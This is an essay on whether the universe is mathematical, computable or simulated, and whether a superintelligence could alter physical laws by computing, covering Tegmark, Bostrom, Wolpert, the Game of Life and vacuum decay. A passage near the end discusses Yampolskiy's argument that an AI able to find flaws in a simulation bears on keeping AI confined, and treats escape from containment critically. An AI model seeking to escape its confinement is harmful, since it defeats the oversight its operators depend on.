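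The other option is to treat the continuum as an approximation, as it is in the equations of fluid flow. Tegmark thinks space and time may be similar, and notes that infinity and the continuum are involved in some of the hardest problems in physics, including the measure problem in eternal inflation. But discrete things can also arise from continuous ones, as the separate atoms of a crystal do from quantum fields in current theory. The analogy with fluids makes a discrete world plausible, but someone still has to produce a discrete theory that matches the successes of the existing ones. Such a theory would remove the main objection to the Computable Universe Hypothesis. A device that kept answering hard halting questions correctly, with no program that could explain its success, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

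### The typicality test

Tegmark's proposed test of Level IV is whether our universe is typical of those with observers. Page gives "typicality" an exact meaning, the probability that a random observation would be at least as extreme as the actual one. In his example, a theory allows three values of some quantity:

| Value | Weight | Smaller tail | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
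| 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| +1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The smaller tail of an observed value is the lesser of the total weight at or below it and the total weight at or above it. The value's typicality is the combined weight of all values whose smaller tail is no larger than its own. For +1, the typicality is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. If the typicality of what we observe is below 0.01, Page would reject the theory with 99 per cent confidence.

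Every number in the table depends on the weights, so the test examines a theory and a weighting together. In the popular essay *Shut up and calculate* (2007), Tegmark writes that a highly atypical value would rule out both the multiverse and his hypothesis, and that the hypothesis has passed the first such test. Both claims are too strong. If a value were highly atypical, he could keep the hypothesis and change the weights. The early studies he relies on were about what observers would see if the amounts of dark matter, dark energy and neutrinos varied from one universe to another. They did not compare worlds with different fundamental equations, so a theory that includes Level II but not Level IV would have passed the same test.

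Peter Woit dismisses the whole approach in his review of Tegmark's book *Our Mathematical Universe*. He mocks the prediction that physicists will keep finding mathematical laws by imagining Large Hadron Collider results that depend on the experimenters' emotional states. He also considers a measure on the space of all mathematical structures nonsensical. That is too harsh if only computable structures exist, because each n-bit description then has a definite weight of 2⁻ⁿ once a code is chosen. However, the hypothesis does not determine which code to use.

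## Whether the universe is itself a computation

In Tegmark's Computable Universe Hypothesis, programs only define the relations in a timeless structure. Supporters of digital physics go further and hold that the universe is a discrete computation that advances step by step, like a running program. They often defend this with evidence for two other claims, that a computer could simulate any physical process and that information is more basic than matter. Someone can accept any one of the three claims without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

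### What a computer could simulate

In 1985 David Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Physicists call this the physical Church–Turing thesis. An ordinary Turing machine cannot meet this standard if nature contains continuous quantities, because such a quantity has more possible values than the machine has states. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could do better.

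*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses a simpler version of the thesis, which holds for a universe if a Turing machine can calculate the universe's state at any later time from its state at the start. The paper also defines a "reverse" thesis, that the universe can contain a machine able to run any program. A universe with a single particle moving steadily along a line could satisfy the first thesis, but it would contain no computers.

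The evidence for the thesis is fairly good. According to Wolpert, nobody has ever proposed an experiment on a closed system whose result would be impossible to compute from a full description of the starting conditions. The nearest thing to a counterexample is a 2015 proof by Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf that no program can determine, for every possible quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. A device that reliably solved the halting problem would conflict with the thesis, but no measurement of a material does, because the proof concerns infinitely large pieces and a program can calculate the energies of any finite piece.

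Even conclusive evidence for the thesis would not show that the universe is a computation, just as a program that forecasts a storm well does not show that the storm is computing.

### A world made of rules

The best-known model of a computational universe is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. It is a cellular automaton, like the grids that Zuse and Fredkin had in mind. Each square cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells update together, by two rules:

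- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

A row of three live cells turns into a column at the next step, then back into a row at the step after that. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the end cells have one each and die. The dead cells just above and below the middle have three live neighbours each, so they become live.

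In Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of five cells called a glider reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Larger patterns called guns produce a steady stream of gliders. A stream can represent bits, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. If a gun's stream crosses an input stream with the right timing, gliders that meet destroy each other. The gun's gliders get through only where the input has a gap, so the output is 1 wherever the input is 0, which makes this a NOT gate. Enthusiasts have combined gates like this into programmable computers, and given enough space, Life can run any program.

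Conway's Game of Life makes digital physics easier to take seriously, because two short rules produce moving objects, a top speed (one cell per step) and computers. But it doesn't show that our world works this way. To show that, someone would have to find a rule that reproduces known physics and predicts something new, or detect a smallest unit of space or time. Lloyd calculated how many operations the universe could have performed, but he calls it "potentially more controversial" to treat that number as the size of a computation the universe is carrying out.

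### Bell's theorem

In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours. John Bell proved in 1964 that, given one further assumption, no deterministic world with such local rules can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

A later version of the proof is very short. A source sends two particles to distant laboratories. Each laboratory picks one of two measurements, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. If the rules are local, the choice on one side can't affect the result on the other. Let A and A′ be the results the left particle would give, and B and B′ the results the right particle would give. Then:

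AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total for each pair of particles is therefore 2 or −2, and the average over many pairs can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. In 2015 a team in Delft measured 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20, using electrons 1.3 kilometres apart. The measurements were too quick for a signal at the speed of light to pass between the electrons.

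The further assumption is that the choice of measurement is independent of the particles' hidden states. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who thinks the world may be a cellular automaton, rejects this assumption. In a fully deterministic world, the particles and the devices that choose the measurements share a common past, so they could be correlated. This is logically possible, but the correlations would have to reproduce the quantum predictions however anybody made the choice. In 2018 experimenters used light from quasars billions of light years away to choose the settings, and the results still agreed with quantum mechanics. Someone could also use the same reasoning to dismiss the result of any drug trial, by supposing that the coin tosses happened to put the healthier patients on the drug.

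A better option is to replace the grid's ordinary bits with quantum bits, which can share entangled states. Bell's theorem doesn't rule out such a grid, or an ordinary computer that simulates our world from outside. In that computer, the memory cells that represent two distant laboratories may be next to each other on a chip.

### Relativity on a grid

Experiments have found no preferred direction in space and no preferred state of rest, but a grid has both. Its rows point in particular directions, and an observer moving past it would see its cells shortened by relativistic contraction.

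The effect on particles is easiest to see for one without mass. On a cubic grid with spacing b, its energy E depends on the three components of its momentum. In units where ħ and the speed of light are 1:

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

In smooth space, the energy would equal the total momentum. On the grid, a particle with total momentum 1/b has an energy of 0.925/b if it moves along a row and 0.950/b if it moves along the diagonal of a cube. At a thousandth of that momentum, the two energies differ by only about three parts in a hundred million, so the most energetic particles are the best place to look for a grid.

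Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, used cosmic rays to limit the spacing, b, of any grid underlying space. Physicists expect few protons from distant galaxies above a certain energy, because faster ones collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space and slow down. Detectors do record a steep drop. A grid would also impose a maximum energy, roughly 1/b, so its spacing must be small enough to allow the energies recorded. Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing is at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. They put the expected drop at 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, about ten times the usual figure, but using the usual figure loosens the limit only to about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ metres.

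If the grid caused the drop, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has found that slightly more high-energy rays come from one side of the sky, but that pattern looks nothing like a cube's symmetry, and an uneven scatter of sources would explain it.

The limit still leaves room for digital physics, because it is around 100 million times the Planck length and a grid at the Planck scale would be far finer. The limit also depends on several assumptions. Beane and colleagues modelled their universe on the way physicists simulate the strong nuclear force today, in boxes a few millionths of a nanometre wide. They assumed a cubic grid at rest relative to the microwave radiation and "unimproved Wilson fermions", the least computing-intensive standard way to put particles such as electrons on a grid. They also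 assumed that protons obey the same energy formula as their parts. They concede that physicists already use better methods, which hide most of the signs of a grid.

A theoretical difficulty seems more serious. John Collins and colleagues argued in 2004 that quantum effects would spread a violation of relativity from the Planck scale to ordinary energies, where it would be large unless someone tuned the constants to cancel it. Beane and colleagues say observations already rule out differences of about one part in 10²¹ between the top speeds of some particles, but they argue that the symmetry of a simulation's grid would prevent the problem. It does so in present calculations, which treat time as a fourth direction in space, but it would not in a grid that updates in ordinary time, as Life does.

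### Networks in place of grids

A discrete world does not have to be a grid. In causal set theory, which Rafael Sorkin and colleagues proposed in 1987, spacetime consists of separate points scattered at random and related only by "before" and "after". Unlike a grid, a random scatter has no rows, so it has no preferred direction, just as raindrops on a pavement don't line up. In spacetime, a random scatter also has no preferred state of rest.

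The Wolfram Physics Project, which Stephen Wolfram launched in 2020, starts from a network of links between points and a rule for rewriting it. For example:

{x, y}, {x, z} → {x, z}, {x, w}, {y, w}, {z, w}

The rule replaces two links that start from the same point with four links and adds a new point. After many rewrites, a tiny network becomes a huge one, and the number of points within a given number of links of a chosen point serves as volume.

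The rule can usually apply in many places at once, so the rewrites can be done in different orders. Some rules are causally invariant, meaning that every order gives the same pattern of which rewrites depend on which. Wolfram's collaborator Jonathan Gorard argues that, for these rules, different orders correspond to observers moving at different speeds, and that relativity follows.

The project's answer to Bell's theorem has changed. In his 2002 book, Wolfram suggested a single deterministic history with extra links between distant particles. Aaronson pointed out that this conflicts with causal invariance, because it would make the order of distant measurements matter. The later version keeps every possible order of rewriting, as branches that split and merge. Bell's proof assumes that each measurement has a single result, so it doesn't apply to this version or to Everett's many-worlds interpretation.

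These are reasonable answers to the standard objections. But the derivation of relativity assumes that the network resembles smooth space on large scales, and nobody has found a rule that meets this assumption and also yields the particles we observe. Wolfram has estimated the distance between neighbouring points at around 10⁻⁹³ metres, far too small for any experiment to detect directly. So digital physics may still be true, but its supporters can't yet point to an observation that favours it over ordinary physics.

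### "It from bit"

John Wheeler coined the slogan "it from bit" in 1989. He proposed that every particle and field, and even spacetime, derives its existence from "apparatus-elicited answers to yes-or-no questions", such as whether a detector clicked. Wheeler's bits come from acts of measurement and require no grid or program, so a person could accept his view and still think digital physics is entirely wrong.

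Black holes provide some of the best evidence. The most information that a region can hold appears to grow with its surface area, at roughly one bit per Planck area. If fields filling the volume were the basic ingredients, we would expect this limit to grow with the volume. Mark Van Raamsdonk has also argued that entanglement holds space together in the kind of universe Maldacena's duality describes, because the two halves of the interior pull apart as the entanglement between the two halves of the boundary decreases.

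These results suggest that spacetime is not fundamental, but they don't show that information is, because entropy and entanglement are properties of quantum states, and a quantum state is normally the state of something. A theory that derived the particles and forces we observe from information alone would be much stronger evidence. Wheeler's own version has the further difficulty that the bits come from an apparatus made of the particles they are supposed to explain.

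### Whether a rock runs every program

A claim that the universe is a computation also needs a definition of "computation" that excludes some things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that a loose definition excludes nothing. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, for six steps. A rock warms slightly, vibrates and erodes, so its exact physical state never repeats. If we call its states at six moments s₁ to s₆, we can define "A" as "s₁, s₃ or s₅" and "B" as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, so it counts as having run the program. We can relabel the rock's states to match any other sequence in the same way. John Searle made a similar point about the wall behind him, which he thought must contain some pattern of molecular movements that matches WordStar, an early word processor. If they are right, the universe is a computation only in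 the uninformative sense that it counts as every computation.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's matching covers only what the rock actually did. To implement a program, an object must also be such that it would make the right transitions from states it never happened to enter. The warming rock failed this requirement as a NOT gate. Chalmers noticed that an object containing something like a clock and a dial could still meet it for any simple program without inputs, so he added a condition on structure. If the program's state has separate parts, such as memory cells, each must correspond to a separate part of the object, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies.

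For Life on a ten-by-ten board, the object would need 100 such parts that behave correctly from all 2¹⁰⁰ starting patterns. A laptop can do this, but a rock almost certainly can't. Chalmers's definition therefore keeps digital physics from being trivial, but it requires supporters of digital physics to identify the parts of nature that serve as cells and the rule by which those parts affect one another.

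### Does incompleteness rule out a simulation?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer could simulate the universe even in principle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A purely computational theory of everything would consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. It would have to be consistent and able to express arithmetic.
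2. By Gödel's theorem, some statements in the language of such a theory are true but unprovable.
3. Some of these truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A simulation is an algorithm, so it would leave these facts out.

They conclude that nature must contain "non-algorithmic understanding". They represent this by adding to the theory a list of truths that no program could generate. On this view, the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible.

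Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that step 4 confuses what a theory can prove with what an algorithm can carry out. No program can determine, for every starting pattern in Life, whether it will eventually settle down, but a program can always compute the next step, because that requires only counting neighbours. To show that a simulation is impossible, one would have to find a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question, and nobody has found one.

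Redden's reply seems correct. Suppose a pattern in the Game of Life grows forever, but we can't prove this from any axioms we accept. A computer running the pattern still leaves nothing out, because the pattern's endless growth consists only of what happens at each step. Faizal and colleagues cite many undecidable problems in physics, including the one about energy gaps, but that one is undecidable only for infinitely large systems.

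They also misstate a theorem they use. Gregory Chaitin showed that a theory can't prove, of any particular string of digits, that its shortest description is longer than a certain limit. They say he showed that a theory can't decide any statement whose shortest description is longer than the limit. But if n is a number with a billion random digits, "n = n" has no short description and is trivial to prove.

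A companion essay, *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025), considers the possibility that only some mathematical truths are physically real. It argues that no algorithm could pick out those truths, so nature would still need something non-algorithmic. This argument repeats the mistake, because a world can follow a rule without an algorithm first picking out which truths are physically real.

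In the journal, Khan's *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026) raised a different point. Khan praised the paper but worried that readers would think only human minds have non-algorithmic understanding. Faizal and colleagues answered in a 2026 letter that they meant nature itself. They wrote that unprovable truths are "objectively actualized in physical reality" whether or not anyone understands them. With this answer they avoid the objection that human reasoning may be inconsistent. But it doesn't answer Redden, since unprovable truths about Life also hold in any computer that runs it.

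### The simulation hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is that our universe is running on a computer in some other world. Unlike digital physics, it requires an outside computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the hypothesis famous in 2003 by arguing that at least one of three things is true: civilizations like ours almost always die out before they can simulate their ancestors, those that survive almost never choose to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

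Let f be the fraction of civilizations that gain the ability, and N the average number of such simulations that each of them runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of people who are simulated is:

fN/(fN + 1)

If one civilization in a thousand gains the ability to simulate people and each of those runs a million simulations, the average number of simulations per civilization (fN) is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the hypothesis that we live in a simulation a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number.

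Wolpert objects that writers often give every universe in an infinite list of possible universes the same probability, which is impossible for the same reason that whole numbers can't all have equal weight. Bostrom's fraction compares people within one world, so the objection mostly doesn't apply if that world is finite. For an infinite world, he suggests calculating the fraction inside a sphere around the computer that runs our simulation, then letting the sphere grow. The answer may then depend on how one counts, as it does in the measure problem.

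Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimates how much energy a simulation would take in a universe with our physics. He calculates the number of bits from the Bekenstein bound and the energy per bit from Landauer's limit, at the temperature of the cosmic microwave background.

| What is simulated | Bits | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observable universe, to the Planck length | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | Over 10³⁰ times what it contains |
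| Earth, to the Planck length | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | The mass of over 100,000 Suns |
| Earth, to 10⁻²³ metres | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | About two minutes of the Sun's output |

Vazza chose the resolution in the last row because physicists have detected neutrinos with wavelengths about that short, and neutrinos can pass through the Earth. The simulation would need a modest amount of energy but a very long time. Light crosses 10⁻²³ metres in about 10⁻³² seconds, so each simulated second takes an enormous number of updates. Lloyd's limits imply that a black hole just large enough to hold the data would need roughly ten million years to compute one simulated second, though nobody inside the simulation would notice the delay.

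Some of these figures are much too high, because ordinary matter holds far less information than the Bekenstein bound allows. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so at ten bits each, describing it would take 10⁵¹ bits, not 10⁷⁵. Vazza also assumes the computer uses the full energy again at every step, which a mostly reversible computer could avoid. Physicists already simulate neutrinos crossing the Earth on ordinary computers, by calculating the chance of a collision without dividing the planet into cells of 10⁻²³ metres.

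Bostrom mainly replies that simulators don't need to simulate the whole Earth. They only have to keep the simulated people from noticing anything wrong, so they could fill in microscopic details when someone looks. Edge and Brown (2026) responded to Vazza in a published commentary, and their post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* argues that the thing to simulate is experience. Vazza thinks that keeping many people's experiments consistent would soon take nearly as much computing as simulating the whole planet, but Edge and Brown object that he gives no argument for this. The computing required is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many shortcuts would go unnoticed. Still, given Vazza's calculation, a detailed simulation by beings with our physics is very unlikely.

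Bostrom's reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, suggests looking for a finite grid, rounding errors in the laws of physics, or signs of shortcuts that save computing power. A clear rounding error would be strong evidence of a simulation, but finding none would mean little, because Bostrom's simulators could use better methods than a grid or edit the memories of anyone who saw a mistake. He expects reports of "glitches" whether or not we are in a simulation, since people hallucinate, misremember and lie.

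Wolpert leaves energy out and asks what is mathematically possible. He proves that a universe that satisfies both the physical Church–Turing thesis and its reverse can contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself. The proof uses a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, which shows how to write a program that can obtain and use its own text, so the computer doesn't have to store an endless series of copies of itself, each inside the last. The simulation runs behind the real events, so it can't be used to see the future. Wolpert also shows that many general questions about which universes simulate which are undecidable.

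This does not contradict Vazza, because Wolpert assumes a computer whose memory can grow without limit. Wolpert notes that a self-simulating universe would contain two identical versions of each of us, and holds that it would be meaningless to ask which is real.

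## Whether a mathematical universe could be changed by computing

In Wolpert's self-simulating universe, one computer eventually contains a complete description of everything, including itself. Editing that description would not change the world, because by Wolpert's definition a program simulates the universe only if its output matches the universe's actual state. If someone edited the output to make electrons heavier, the description would be false and the electrons would stay as they were.

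The edit would also come too late, because the computer always finishes after the moment it describes. Wolpert proves this by contradiction. If the computer had finished by that moment, its memory would contain a description of the whole universe, including the memory itself. That description would be too long to fit, because it would also have to cover everything outside the memory.

Forecasters simulate storms every day without affecting them. So even if reality is mathematical, we would need a special reason to think that computing something could change it. That reason would depend on whether the world is a timeless structure, a process that follows a rule, or a program on someone else's computer.

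### If the world is a timeless structure

Tegmark calls a mathematical structure "immutable". Time is part of the structure, so there is no time outside it in which it could change. Changing a digit in his numerical code for the two-element group gives the code for a different structure but does not change the group. Similarly, a structure with heavier electrons would be a different structure from ours.

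This argument rules out rewriting the structure, but it does not refute the direct claim. In the bird's view of the whole structure, nothing changes, and a greenhouse vent opening is a closed vent at one time and an open one at a later time. In the same way, the structure might contain a certain computation at one time and heavier electrons everywhere afterwards. Tegmark's definition allows structures with and without that pattern, and we can find out which kind we live in only through physics. His hypothesis therefore does not support the direct claim.

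Computing a new world would not create it if, as Tegmark believes, every mathematical structure already exists. He thinks the idea that it would do so mistakenly equates the steps of a computation with the passage of time in the simulated world. A computer could store a universe's entire history as data without calculating anything. Tegmark suspects that a complete description of our universe and its quantum branches would fit on a memory stick, and he finds it absurd that the stick could affect whether they exist.

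People who reject Tegmark's view have a simpler reason to reach the same conclusion. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008) argues that a simulated universe consists of states of the hardware that runs it, so it remains a simulation however realistic it is.

Tegmark does leave open whether a world exists "more" in some sense if somebody also simulates it. If so, computing might affect how much weight a world has in the measure problem, but it wouldn't change what happens in that world.

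Another argument for the direct claim starts from Tegmark's Level IV, where every mathematical structure exists. He discusses a theological argument that one of these structures must contain an omnipotent God, who could enter all the others, including ours. The same argument would apply equally to an all-powerful computer. Tegmark replies that not every imaginable world corresponds to a well-defined structure. A stronger answer is that separate structures have no relations to one another. If a computer could act on our electrons, it would be related to them and therefore part of our structure.

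### If the world follows a rule

In digital physics, the world does change step by step, so the immutability argument is less relevant. Conway's Game of Life shows why computing still could not change the rule. The rule can be written as a function F:

next state of a cell = F(its current state, its number of live neighbours)

The rule F is the same for every cell at every step. A pattern is an arrangement of live and dead cells, so it can only supply the inputs to F. A computer made of gliders can run any program, including one that works out what would happen under a different rule, but each of its own cells still obeys F. If a cell's next state differed from F's output, the grid would no longer be running Life. The proof doesn't depend on how large, fast or intelligent the pattern is.

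A computer in Life can still affect distant cells by sending something to them. Suppose the computer contains a model of a blinker, the row of three cells that keeps turning into a column and back, and the real blinker is 1,000 cells away along a diagonal. Editing the model does nothing to the real blinker. A glider sent by the computer could disturb it, but would take about 4,000 steps to reach it.

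Being able to compute anything computable doesn't mean being able to build everything. Esolang's *Game of Life* describes a pattern, found by Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä in 2022, that fits in a 22-by-28 rectangle and can appear only if it was already there one step earlier. It must therefore have been there from the start. A computer in Life could store a description of the pattern in 616 bits, but it could never build the pattern where it did not already exist.

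A defender of the direct claim could reply that our known laws may be less fundamental than the rule F. Life contains an example of laws that can change. LifeWiki's *OTCA metapixel* describes a square pattern, 2,048 cells on each side, that Brice Due completed in 2006. It behaves like one giant cell, which takes 35,328 ordinary steps to update. The presence or absence of small patterns called eaters encodes the giant cell's own rule. The pattern has two columns of nine places for eaters, with one place in each column for every possible number of live neighbours from 0 to 8.

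Someone could switch the giant cells from Life to HighLife, a rule in which a dead cell also becomes live if it has six live neighbours, by changing one eater in every giant cell. For creatures made of giant cells, this would be a change in a law of nature.

But those creatures couldn't make the change themselves. The design works for every arrangement of live and dead giant cells, so nothing the creatures did would permanently disturb an eater. Only something outside the design could do that, such as a stray glider obeying the ordinary rules of Life. So if our laws depend on a deeper rule, a superintelligence could change them only if it could act on that deeper level.

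### If the world is a simulation

The simulation hypothesis supports the direct claim more than the other two views do, because it implies that our laws are part of a program that someone could edit. However, the program runs on the host computer, and we are in much the same position as the creatures made of giant cells. A simulated superintelligence could change the program only through a flaw that let simulated events overwrite it, or through an input channel, such as requests that simulators notice and answer. Bostrom notes that simulators could intervene in ways that break our laws of nature, but they would still have to obey the laws of their own world.

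Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, argues that researchers should investigate whether such a flaw exists. His reasons are that most known software has bugs, hundreds of scholars take the simulation hypothesis seriously, and access to the outside world could bring immense benefits. Players have inserted new code into a video game using only its standard controllers, and Yampolskiy suggests that a sufficiently intelligent character could have done the same from inside the game. He expects a superintelligence to be better than people at finding flaws in our world.

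Yampolskiy also connects the question to AI safety. He argues that either people can keep an AI permanently confined, or an AI could help us escape from a simulation. This argument is too simple, because one container may have a flaw that another lacks. He concedes that simulators much cleverer than us may have built a world we can't escape from.

The video game is weaker evidence than it looks because players could study it from outside and start again after every failure, which its characters could not do. Yampolskiy himself mentions researchers who used standard scientific methods to study an old Atari game system and learned very little about how it worked. If Vazza is right that only a universe with very different physics could simulate ours, we would know even less about the computer we were trying to exploit.

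There is no good evidence of a flaw in the supposed simulation. Yampolskiy accepts that nobody can currently read or write a host's code, and he lists activities that have had no measurable effect on it, including prayer, bitcoin mining and running the Large Hadron Collider. Effects such as entanglement follow the equations of quantum mechanics very reliably, whereas a glitch would depart from the usual laws, so they are poor evidence for his idea that strange quantum effects may be glitches. In a LessWrong discussion of *How to Escape From the Simulation*, the published version of Yampolskiy's paper, a commenter observes that our world seems self-consistent, with no continuing interference from outside.

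A superintelligence might still affect a simulated world just by computing a great deal. Bostrom suggests that simulators could intervene when a simulated civilization uses too much computing power, or could end the simulation. The computing would then change the world through its load on the simulators' hardware, but the superintelligence would not control the result. Bostrom compares trying to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion, which would be foolish because it could not work and even more foolish if it could.

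### What changing the laws could mean in known physics

Physicists know of cases where something like a law of nature changes. The fundamental equations stay the same, but matter or a field enters an unusual state.

One example is a family of magnetic materials called quantum spin ice. Their atoms sit at the corners of tetrahedra and act like tiny magnets that point into or out of each tetrahedron. At low temperatures, each tetrahedron tends to have two magnets pointing in and two pointing out. Places that break this pattern behave like electric charges, and ripples in the pattern behave like light.

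Pace, Morampudi and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergent Fine Structure Constant of Quantum Spin Ice Is Large*, calculated how strongly these imitation charges and light interact. In ordinary physics, the fine-structure constant measures this strength:

α = e²/ħc

Here e is the electric charge, in suitable units, and c is the speed of light. For the material, Pace and colleagues found e² = 0.04ag and c = 0.51ag/ħ, where a is the spacing of the crystal and g is the energy of a basic interaction between the magnets. Both a and g cancel, so α is 0.04/0.51, or about 0.08, more than ten times its ordinary value of about 1/137. The imitation light would travel at about one metre per second. Changing the interactions between the magnets could tune α to anything from zero to about 0.2.

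The electrons in the material's atoms would still obey the ordinary laws of electromagnetism, even though an observer who could see only the material's charges and light would think those laws had changed. Pace and colleagues point out that experimenters can measure the ordinary fine-structure constant in a semiconductor and get the same value as in empty space, whatever the crystal's imperfections. The energy g corresponds to a temperature of about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so using these altered laws requires a suitable crystal and a refrigerator that can get that cold.

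A more drastic possibility is a change in the vacuum, the lowest-energy state that empty space has settled into. The Higgs field fills space and gives particles such as electrons their mass. Its present value may be like a ball resting in a hollow above a deeper valley. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains that, if no unknown particles interfere, the top quark's influence makes the Higgs field's interaction with itself turn negative near 10¹⁰ GeV, roughly a million times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. Our vacuum would be completely stable only if the top quark's mass were below about 171.5 GeV, and the standard average of the measurements is too close to that threshold to tell whether it is. If the vacuum is not stable, it should still last much longer than the universe has existed.

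If the field reached the deeper valley somewhere, it would form a bubble of the new vacuum. The bubble would grow at essentially the speed of light, according to *Spontaneous symmetry breaking, gauge hierarchy and electroweak vacuum metastability* (2024). *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) states that such bubbles would destabilize all other particles and destroy the universe we know. The existing equations determine the new state, so the superintelligence could not choose it, and the bubble would destroy the superintelligence too.

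Vacuum decay would also be extremely hard to start. *High-energy limit of collision-induced false vacuum decay* (Demidov and Levkov, 2015) studied particle collisions in a simplified model with one dimension of space. The chance of starting a bubble was exponentially small at every energy. More energy raised the chance up to a threshold, but any energy above that stayed with the colliding particles. Real space has three dimensions, so the result may not carry over exactly. However, Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays had already collided at far higher energies than particle accelerators could reach, evidently without starting a bubble.

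Physicists have simulated this kind of change. Humar, Desaules and colleagues (2026), in *Resonant false vacuum decay in two dimensions on a 4000-qubit quantum annealer*, used a chip whose quantum bits each point up or down. All the bits pointing up represented the present vacuum, and all of them pointing down represented the deeper one. A bubble of A flipped bits, with a boundary P units long, changes the energy by:

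ΔE = 2JP − 2hA

J is the coupling strength between neighbours, and h is the strength of a field that favours "down". Flipping a bit next to a single flipped bit adds one unit of area and two of boundary, which changes the energy by 4J − 2h. When h = 2J, the energy change is zero, so the bubble can grow freely. Humar and colleagues flipped one bit, varied the field through this value, and watched a branching bubble spread across the chip.

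The vacuum in the laboratory stayed the same, because the "vacuum" that decayed was an arrangement of currents in superconducting circuits. Even that arrangement changed only because the chip's electronics applied the right fields to it.

### How computable physics supports the guided claim

The spin-ice calculation also illustrates a connection between physical law and the power of computers. Pace and colleagues simulated up to 96 magnets and found that one additional interaction could raise α to about 0.2, so experimenters now know which interaction to adjust. A superintelligence could run similar calculations for many more materials and suggest which ones to make. If David Deutsch is right that anything the laws of physics permit can be achieved with the right knowledge, simulation could provide much of that knowledge.

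Simulation is useful for design if the relevant physics is computable, and Wolpert says physicists broadly suppose that it is. The physics could be computable even if the world is more than a mathematical structure. For example, if electrons have some inner nature that mathematics leaves out, a program can still predict how they move. Simulation would be less useful in a world that was purely mathematical but not computable. Computability therefore supports the guided claim whether or not premise 1 is true.

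As in chemistry, exact calculations soon become impractical. The calculations for 96 magnets were feasible partly because Pace and colleagues considered only arrangements that follow the two-in, two-out pattern. An experimenter would still have to make a material and cool it to check whether it behaved as predicted.

### The appeal to unknown physics

The best remaining defence of the direct claim is that physics is incomplete. Nobody has a tested theory of quantum gravity or knows what dark matter is. No physicist in 1800 could have explained radio, and a superintelligence might discover something just as surprising. Current physics may be wrong about which effects can occur, which is a good reason not to call the direct claim impossible.

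However, this defence does not need premise 1. Unknown laws could allow or forbid the direct claim whether the world is mathematics or is merely described by it. Someone who relies on them has given up the original argument and needs evidence for those particular laws.

The comparison with radio also fits the guided claim better. Radio waves are a physical channel, and using them takes a transmitter, a receiver and a power supply. If a computer could alter distant electrons through an undiscovered field, that field would be a physical channel too, and the part of the computer that produced it would be an actuator. This discovery would be astonishing and could make a superintelligence much more powerful, but engineers would still have to learn what hardware produces the field and how much energy it takes.

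If computation itself changed electrons, the same program would have the same effect whether it ran on silicon chips, brass gears or jars of water. No known law of physics works like this. Such a law would also be hard to formulate, because the same voltages could represent the mass of an electron in one program and the price of a house in another. A law that changed electrons in the first case and houses in the second would have to depend on how people interpret the voltages.

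Redden notes that theorists have proposed several designs for machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can, such as the halting problem, but nobody has shown that any of them could be built. Such a machine would provide more answers, but it would still need an actuator to act on them. A machine in the Game of Life that could determine which patterns would run forever would still have to send a glider to stop one.

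Some evidence also counts against the direct claim, at least at the scale of present computers. Physicists who simulate the strong nuclear force have often given quarks more than their real mass to make the calculations easier, and real quarks have not become noticeably heavier. Comparisons of atomic clocks show that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's changes by less than about one part in 10¹⁶ a year, even though the world's computing power has grown enormously. The effect might appear only in much larger computations, or only in the right program, but nobody has given a reason to expect either.
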